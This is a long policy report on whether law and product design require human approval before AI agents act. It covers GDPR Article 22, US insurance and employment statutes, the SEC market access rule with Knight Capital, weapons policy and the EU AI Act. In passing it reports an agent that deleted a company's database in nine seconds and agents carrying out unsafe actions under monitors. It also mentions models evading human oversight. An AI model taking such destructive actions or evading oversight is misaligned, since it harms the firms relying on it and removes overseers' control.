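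**Saved copies** can make approval unnecessary, but for fewer actions than one might expect. When Waghmare and Sufi assumed that the software saved a copy of private files before adding to them, approval requests in the harmless runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,903. Most of the other requests concerned bookings, orders and messages, which a copy of a file cannot undo. Copies would be much more useful to a programmer whose agent mainly edits files, and a firm could extend them to databases. Someone still has to decide when to restore a copy, since doing so can erase a colleague's later work.

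A second reviewer has the strongest experimental support if the reviewer is a machine. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. In ordinary use, among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose between the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where the contents of each file came from, detected 89% of violations in a separate evaluation. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%.

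Adding human review to the automated reviewer would have helped very little in Anthropic's test. The automated reviewer let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. Together, the two would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. A person who saw only the few cases flagged as doubtful might add more, but only if they refused the dangerous ones. In Yan's experiment, the AI reviewer referred all seven out-of-scope actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them.

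Letting an automated reviewer block actions avoids this, but it will sometimes block legitimate work, so users need a way around it. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer method or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve a few actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. A user who wants to go ahead with one of these has to leave the automated review mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than clicking "yes".

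## Where does the law already require a human decision?

Several laws already restrict what software may do on its own, but each covers a narrow field. In California, only a licensed professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary on an insurer's behalf. US stockbrokers must have systems that automatically reject oversized orders. The limits on weapons are mostly government policies, which are easier to change than laws and which courts are unlikely to enforce.

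### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The broadest of these rules is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, so if a bank uses an agent to refuse loans, the bank is responsible, not the laboratory that made the model. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

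The right has three exceptions, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An organisation may leave the decision to software if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. Where the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. A bank may therefore be able to refuse a loan automatically and have an employee review the refusal only if the applicant objects. Reviewing a decision afterwards can work for a loan, because the bank can reverse the refusal, but it would be useless for a deletion that nobody can undo.

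A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve automated decisions without really reviewing them. When Uber closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, it said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown their role to be more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. These rulings address careless approval more directly than most statutes do, but they came years after the decisions in dispute.

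In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A first compromise draft among member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not adopted a position when The Paypers published *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form. The United Kingdom has replaced its version with four articles that allow more automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*).

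### Health insurance and employment in US states

Some US states require a person to act before certain decisions take effect. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) cover refusals of medical care. California's SB 947, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers workplace discipline and dismissal. All three are now law. Colorado's governor approved HB 26-1139 on 2 June 2026, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1139* (2026) lists it as signed. California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September.

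| Law | Who must comply | What a person must do | Penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers, including those that use outside reviewers | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional decides whether care is medically necessary | Administrative penalties for each failure; a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime | 1 January 2025 |
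| Colorado HB 26-1139 | Health insurers | A competent licensed professional reviews and approves each denial based on medical necessity | None in the act itself | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Public and private employers | Someone corroborates a disciplinary or dismissal decision that relies primarily on software | $500 per violation | 1 July 2027 |

California already barred any *individual* other than a licensed professional from refusing care on medical grounds, but an insurer could argue that software is not an individual. SB 1120 rules out that argument by barring software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Its next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a licensed professional, which, read literally, includes approvals. Colorado avoids this ambiguity by expressly allowing AI to speed up approvals.

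It makes sense to treat approvals and denials differently, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial may leave a patient without treatment until it is too late. Delay can harm the patient in the same way, so California sets deadlines for the human decision. The insurer normally has five business days after receiving the information it needs, and no more than 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health.

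SB 1120 also requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's circumstances, among other things. When an insurer refuses care, it must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call that person, which makes it harder for the insurer to blame the software.

Concern about automated denials of care led to the law. The California Medical Association, which sponsored the bill, cited reports and allegations that insurers' algorithms had wrongly denied necessary care in *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024). The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare and other large insurers had faced class actions over their use of AI.

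A doctor's signature gives patients little protection if the doctor doesn't read the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer program to help them refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the same practice would be hard to defend under SB 1120. The law lets regulators inspect the software, but it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require insurers to measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch.

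Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a person has to corroborate the result, and the employer can't use the result if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The statute does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over the phrase.

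The required check may be weaker than it sounds. Khan's (2026) overview of US legislation, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, describes the bill as requiring reviewers to compile their own evidence, but the final text lets them use the data the software used. If the software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because of a faulty timesheet, a manager who rereads the timesheet will probably agree. To discover the error, the manager would have to talk to the worker's supervisor, which the law allows but does not require.

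A fine of $500 is also small. Suppose a proper check takes an hour of a manager's time, which costs $60, and the employer thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught if it skips the check. The expected fine is $50, less than the cost of the check. The real risk is higher, because the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and legal costs. Once either has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. This helps dismissed workers, who can rarely see how the employer reached its decision.

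The No Robo Bosses Act reflects several compromises. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 as too broad, according to Fisher Phillips' *California governor vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the earlier bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators then removed workers' right to sue from the new bill. When an app closes a delivery driver's account, the law covers the driver only if the company employs them.

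Other states' rules vary. Khan reports that Washington requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit, while Texas bars algorithms from denying benefits at all. Virginia requires only some human involvement in important criminal justice decisions. Khan warns that under the weakest rules even a cursory review can become a way around the law. A separate Colorado law gives people notice that AI will influence a decision, such as one about a job or a loan, and lets them appeal afterwards, according to Colorado Newsline's *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*. The EU AI Act has a stricter check for one use, remote biometric identification, where two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it.

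These laws would apply to an AI agent that refused a claim or dismissed a worker, although their drafters were thinking mainly of software that produces a score or a recommendation. For example, an insurer can't avoid SB 1120 by letting the software send the refusal itself.

### Automatic limits on stock market orders

Stock market regulators did not require a person to review each order, because people can't keep up with orders that computers send within fractions of a second. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers access. The rule is binding, and the SEC can fine brokers that break it.

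The broker's systems have to check every order before it reaches the exchange, but no person has to approve each one. The systems must reject orders that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker has to control these checks itself and can't leave them to the customer. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they meet the rule.

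Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, showed what happens without such limits. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician forgot one of them. That server still contained an old, unused function, and the new software used a signal that had once switched that function on. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, the signal reached that server and started the old function.

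The old function split a large order into small ones and kept sending them until it had bought or sold enough shares. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the function no longer stopped when the large order was filled. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions and needed a rescue from outside investors within days.

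Knight's staff had a chance to stop this before the market opened. The firm's systems sent them 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff misunderstood the fault and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

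An automatic limit can work even if nobody understands the fault. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute. If its systems had rejected all further orders once these positions reached $300 million, trading would have stopped after about two minutes. At the same average rate of loss, Knight would have lost around $20 million instead of $460 million. The account that collected the positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders.

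The market access rule was already in force, but it did not prevent the loss. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule, which was small compared with the $460 million it lost through its own mistake. If the prospect of such a loss didn't make Knight connect its limits, a larger fine might not have either. Regular inspection might have helped more. EU rules for algorithmic trading require similar checks and a "kill" function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

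An AI agent that trades shares through a US broker is subject to the same checks as a person or an older trading program. The SEC's rule applies to the order, so the SEC did not have to define an AI agent or predict what one might do. The checks limit how much damage a series of bad trades can do before someone notices, but they do not test whether a trade is wise.

### Cancelling trades after a mistake

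Stock exchanges can also reverse some erroneous trades. Under the rules that US exchanges used in 2012, a trading firm normally had 30 minutes to ask for a review of a "clearly erroneous" trade, meaning one whose price was too far from the last reported price. For a stock that had just traded at $40, the usual threshold during market hours was 5%, so an exchange could cancel a purchase at $43 but not one at $41.

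The threshold was much higher, at 30%, when an error affected 20 or more stocks, so the $40 stock would have had to trade at $52 or above. This is why exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 154 stocks. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, refused to go beyond the rules to cancel more.

Schapiro's refusal protected the people on the other side of the trades. Someone who sold shares to Knight at 10:00 may have used the money to buy other shares at 10:05. If exchanges could cancel any trade that one side regretted, nobody could rely on a completed sale. A high threshold and a short deadline for cancellations limit this uncertainty. The thresholds also have to be public in advance. The cryptocurrency exchange in *Quoine v B2C2* lost in court because it cancelled trades without a right to do so. By contrast, every firm that trades on a US stock exchange has already accepted that exchange's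 rules.

Since 2013 US markets have also used automatic price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price, so exchanges have fewer trades to cancel. A legislature could combine the two methods for agents' payments or deletions by setting a hard limit on the amount and allowing a short period to cancel anything within that limit.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers' statements about human control go further than their enforceable law. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is policy, so a later administration can replace it.

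The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Only Congress can repeal this policy, but it carries no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have banned federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it.

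On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has political value because the two countries had not made this commitment together before. But it is not a treaty, it does not say what counts as human control, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to check compliance.

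The decision to launch nuclear weapons is only the last step in a process, and a president might personally make that decision because of a false warning from software. The US policy covers actions that *inform* the decision, while the statement by Biden and Xi refers only to the decision itself.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit or when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone that a soldier steers and fires remotely is not an autonomous weapon.

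The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. US policy does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the situation. For example, a ship's defence system may have to shoot down missiles faster than its crew could approve each shot, so the relevant judgment is the decision to switch it on.

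The directive requires senior officials to review and approve many kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces use them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military needs. The directive binds the Defense Department's staff, but it is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and a civilian injured by an autonomous weapon can't sue under it. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive, which makes it harder to repeal unnoticed.

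International humanitarian law binds every government that fights a war. The parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Courts can try individuals for serious violations as war crimes. These rules apply whatever the weapon, but they do not expressly require a person to approve each attack. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will hit may struggle to comply.

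Governments have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons since the mid-2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva, ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The 128 parties gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

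About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the treaty's parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing the *Guardian*, adds that Russia drew out the talks to resist stricter limits.

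The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have agreed for the first time to develop an instrument, but the countries that opposed a binding one can block it in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s. In October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind them, though it might influence what they do.

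### Binding rules for agents in China and South Korea

The main AI laws in China and South Korea, like the EU and US rules, regulate particular uses of AI or decisions about people. They do not require AI agents in general to obtain a person's consent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. Companies can meet this duty through human monitoring alone. The high-impact category includes certain uses in health care, energy, hiring and lending, but would normally exclude an agent that tidies a software firm's storage. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's data protection law also lets people refuse some fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights.

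In China, the binding rule that comes closest to requiring a human decision is Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. If an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision that software made alone. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. Like the GDPR's Article 22, the article protects the subject of a decision and does not cover a firm whose own agent deletes its files. China has no single AI law, and its 2023 measures on generative AI mainly regulate services that produce text, images and other content for the public.

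A legislature that wants a general consent rule would therefore find no ready model in either country.

### Why a deleted database falls outside these rules

Lawmakers wrote the binding rules for events they could name in advance, such as refusing treatment, dismissing a worker or sending an order to an exchange. They were usually responding to a specific complaint. Patients and doctors objected to automated refusals, and a federation of labour unions sponsored SB 947. The SEC acted because some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges without checks. In each case, victims or critics could explain what had gone wrong and who should have prevented it.

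Most of these rules also rely on a regulator that already supervised the field. California's health regulator licenses health plans and inspects them regularly, so checking their use of AI adds to its existing work. Most firms that use coding agents have no equivalent regulator. A legislature could give a regulator that job, but the regulator would have to supervise companies of every kind, from car rental software to television production.

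The PocketOS deletion would not trigger any of the rules on human decisions. The agent temporarily removed many customers' records, but it did not decide anything about a particular customer or send an order to a stock exchange. If the records had concerned people in the EU, Article 32 of the GDPR might have applied. It requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss and, where appropriate, to be able to restore access to it quickly. A regulator could fine a company with no usable backup. But the company could comply by keeping good backups, without making its agent ask for permission. The article also does not protect data that isn't about people, such as source code or an unreleased television season.

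The existing rules also suggest that requiring human approval is not always the best limit. The health insurance laws rely on a professional's judgment about one patient, and in California the professional has up to five days. The market access rule relies on automatic limits because the damage can happen in seconds. The PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, was closer to Knight's situation than to an insurance claim. Railway, the hosting company, was in a position similar to a stockbroker's because the instruction had to pass through its systems. The law requires a broker to block certain orders, whereas Railway chose to delay deletions and could reverse that decision.

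## Why does the EU AI Act set no such limit for most agents?

The EU AI Act regulates an AI system according to the use its maker intends or the product it belongs to. The system's individual actions have little effect on which rules apply. Suppose a recruitment firm and a car rental firm use agents built on the same model, and each agent deletes a folder of personal records by mistake. The recruitment agent is high-risk, so its provider will have to design it for human oversight. The rental agent is probably not high-risk, even though it made the same mistake.

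The EU took this approach from its product safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for and assesses its risks before selling it. A company can therefore work out its duties in advance, and software that recommends films doesn't have to meet the same requirements as software that analyses X-rays. But a rule about one kind of action by any system doesn't fit easily into a law organised around each product's purpose.

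### A general office agent under the Act

The bookkeeper's assistant is a general office agent that its provider sells for handling email, files and invoices. It is an AI system under the Act because it operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The Act's examples of outputs don't include actions, but Hacker and Holweg point out that the list is not exhaustive.

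The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, but not paying invoices. The assistant normally isn't high-risk either, because it isn't a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and its provider doesn't intend it for a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring.

Careless marketing could change that result. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking job applicants.

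A month before the draft appeared, Hacker and Holweg had argued that a general purpose does not make a system high-risk. The Act already has a rule for customers who use a general system for a high-risk purpose, which Hacker and Holweg say would be pointless if every general system were high-risk from the start. Under the Commission's reading, the rule would still apply when a customer ignores an exclusion that the provider stated clearly. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

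On either reading, providers can keep most office agents out of the high-risk category by clearly excluding high-risk uses. If the bookkeeper's employer then uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate with the employer, which a 2026 amendment specifies includes sharing technical documentation and known failure modes. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use.

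Adding an approval step doesn't change whether an agent is classed as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change what a system is for. A provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by making a hiring agent ask for consent, and an office agent doesn't become high-risk just because it deletes files without asking.

The table shows which duties apply to the office agent, with dates from National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* and the European Commission.

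| Part of the Act | Who must comply | What it means for the office agent | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Providers and deployers | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | February 2025 |
| AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Support for staff in learning to use the agent | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | The model's developer | Documentation for the agent's provider, and risk management for the most advanced models | August 2025 |
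| Transparency | Mainly providers | People must know when they are talking to AI, and synthetic content needs a machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Usually nothing | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

None of these duties requires the assistant to ask before it pays an invoice or deletes a folder. In Hacker and Holweg's reading, the transparency duty does not even require an agent that emails a restaurant to disclose that it is AI, because the staff read its output without interacting with the system itself. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but enforcement does not add a duty to ask first.

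### Article 14 and the power to intervene

If the assistant were high-risk, the Act's rules on human oversight (given in full on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) would require its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

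Article 14 requires human monitoring and obliges the provider to make intervention possible, but it doesn't require anyone to approve an action before the system takes it. A high-risk agent could therefore have a working stop button and still delete a database in nine seconds, as the agent at PocketOS did.

A lawyer could argue that such an agent breaks Article 14 anyway, because people can't "effectively" oversee an action that finishes before they can stop it. The article also requires oversight measures to match a system's risks and autonomy. On this argument, the provider of a highly autonomous agent might have to add an approval step for its most serious actions. The argument is plausible, but no court can test it in an actual case until the article applies, and a provider could reply that backups or automatic limits were a proportionate alternative.

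The power to reverse an output also helps little when the action is irreversible. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the event that should trigger it. They call it naive to assume, as the article does, that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

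The Act also leaves a gap between the provider and the deployer. The provider may build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to put in place. For example, a provider could instruct deployers to have a manager approve every deletion. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to setting up complex oversight measures. The Act clearly requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend it when certain risks arise. A deployer could do all of this without creating the approval step.

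### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the Act does require human approval for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, two people would have to confirm the match before the stadium turned the visitor away.

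This rule specifies a triggering event (a match), what must wait (any action or decision based on it) and who must check. A legislature could write a rule for agents in the same form, for example by barring any payment above a certain sum to a new payee until two employees have confirmed the account number.

According to Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, this rule exists because an incorrect match has significant consequences. The recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. Two separate checks should catch more errors than one. If each person wrongly confirmed 40% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 16%. In practice, the two people look at the same blurred image and know that the software found a match, so they will often make the same mistakes.

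EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. The rule also depends on the high-risk category, so it will not apply until 2 December 2027. It suits systems that produce a limited number of matches. Two people could not separately check every tool call an office agent makes, although they could check a few large payments a day.

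### The code of practice and the Commission's guidance

Most agents run on a general-purpose model, so the Act's rules for those models extend to agents that its high-risk rules don't cover. A code of practice explaining how developers can comply appeared in July 2025, after nine months of drafting with more than 1,000 participants. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta has refused.

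The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, meaning that their advanced capabilities could have significant effects across the EU market or society. Developers must always assess four such risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. They must also test how a model behaves as part of an agent that uses tools over a long task. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it.

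This could make agents safer, since a model that evades human oversight is a danger in any product. But an agent that deletes one firm's bookings by mistake does not create a risk on that scale. The code also lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools for monitoring incidents, but makes none of them mandatory. Gardhouse and colleagues found no discussion of emergency stops or specific oversight procedures for agents.

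The European Commission's later guidance on the code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), explains how a developer should assign responsibility within its own organisation for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk. The people with these jobs may influence whether a model goes on sale, but they do not approve a customer's payments.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them. A model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it poses systemic risk. The document mentions no duty to obtain consent before an agent acts, and the Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". It has invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security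 of agents.

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). A general-purpose system is a product built on a general-purpose model. But Hacker and Holweg explain that the Act imposes almost no extra duties on such systems as a class; the extra duties fall on the model's developer.

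The newest official guidance is the Commission's guidelines on transparency, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). The industry group AAIF says the guidelines name agents as an example of systems that must tell people they are AI. A supplier who knows that an order came from an agent can query a mistake sooner, but disclosure doesn't stop the agent from sending the order.

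### Repair the Act or look beyond it?

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's basic design is wrong for agents. It treats a model or system as a fixed product whose risks a company can assess before sale, but an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives later. If an employee connects the office assistant to the firm's bank account, the assistant becomes far more dangerous, but its classification stays the same. Companies also have to classify their own systems, which is difficult even without agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. That research predates the final text of the Act, so the share may now be lower.

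They next criticize the Act for dividing responsibility among firms that each see only part of the problem. The Act also leaves out many of the companies that make agents' tools, since they are neither model developers nor system providers. Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, would probably be one of them. For high-risk systems, the Act relies on contracts between providers and such suppliers. Those contracts would not oblige a hosting company to delay deletions unless the provider had asked for a delay.

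Regulators receive information about agents only occasionally, mostly before a product goes on sale or in periodic updates. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, but only if they can establish a causal link to the system or model. That is hard when the model, the tools and the customer's settings all contributed.

Enforcement is also divided. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems that developers build on their own models. If a small company sells the bookkeeping assistant, a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model inside it. If the model's developer sells the assistant, the AI Office supervises both.

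The AI Office had 125 staff in six units in late 2025, and the experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 200 people working on the Act. Its senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Staffing and pay matter most for rules that require a regulator to evaluate models. Checking whether a firm has a record of consent for each large payment would take less technical skill, but the regulator would have far more firms to inspect.

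Hacker and Holweg accept that agents strain the Act but see "no major urgency" for reform. They consider a new category for general agents that many other companies build on. In favour of it, they argue that dealing with a risk once at the source is cheaper than making every customer deal with it, and that the software around a model can add risks. Their example is a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops worldwide, which fits none of the high-risk categories. Against it, they argue that most of the risk comes from the model, which the Act already regulates, and that another layer of rules would burden small firms.

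Hacker and Holweg also rely on other laws to fill the gaps, including liability rules and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several more that providers must follow at the same time, such as the Data Act and the Digital Services Act. But the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk duties, so much of the protection that Hacker and Holweg describe will not exist for another year.

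The two papers differ mainly on whether amending the Act would be enough. Hacker and Holweg would keep its structure and add a compulsory oversight schedule for autonomous agents in high-risk uses, with minimum intervals between reviews. They would also require model developers to help customers who become providers. Gardhouse and colleagues would look beyond the Act to the laws that govern the settings where agents operate, such as contract law and financial regulation, and would give regulators more expertise and continuous information.

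Gardhouse and colleagues' approach is more useful for irreversible actions, because permissions and outside services determine what an agent can destroy. A scheduled review would find a deletion only after it happened, and the schedule would not apply to the office agent. Hacker and Holweg's contract law proposal, which reserves some legal acts for people, comes closer to a limit on actions.

### Did technology outrun the law?

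The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first of them will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

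Agents seem to be a good example of what legal scholars call the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law can. The UK's AI Security Institute found that tools that change something outside the agent more than doubled their share of use after the Act entered into force. The Act's drafters could not have studied how such agents fail in ordinary offices.

The timeline also contains evidence against this explanation. Legislators changed the proposal when general-purpose models became important, and their definition of an AI system was broad enough to include agents. Technical standards can be late even when the technology isn't changing, and Gardhouse and colleagues report that late standards were a key factor in the 2026 delay. They expected the standards, which explain how to comply, only in the last quarter of 2026.

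What lawmakers choose to regulate probably matters more than how quickly they act. The US market access rule covers AI agents because it applies to orders, whoever or whatever places them. A 2021 EU rule requiring consent before software erased a firm's only copy of its customer records would have covered agents too. By contrast, a law that depends on intended use needs updating whenever companies sell products with no particular use in mind.

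David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and change has become slow and expensive. In 2021 the EU could have restricted agents with little opposition from firms that used them, but it had no record of incidents to show which actions to restrict. It now has hundreds of incident reports, but large companies have built agents into their work.

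Collingridge's dilemma is less severe for narrow limits. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, did not require its customers to give up their agents. A duty to delay certain deletions or confirm certain payments would probably remain affordable however common agents became, whereas forcing companies to replace the models inside their products would not.

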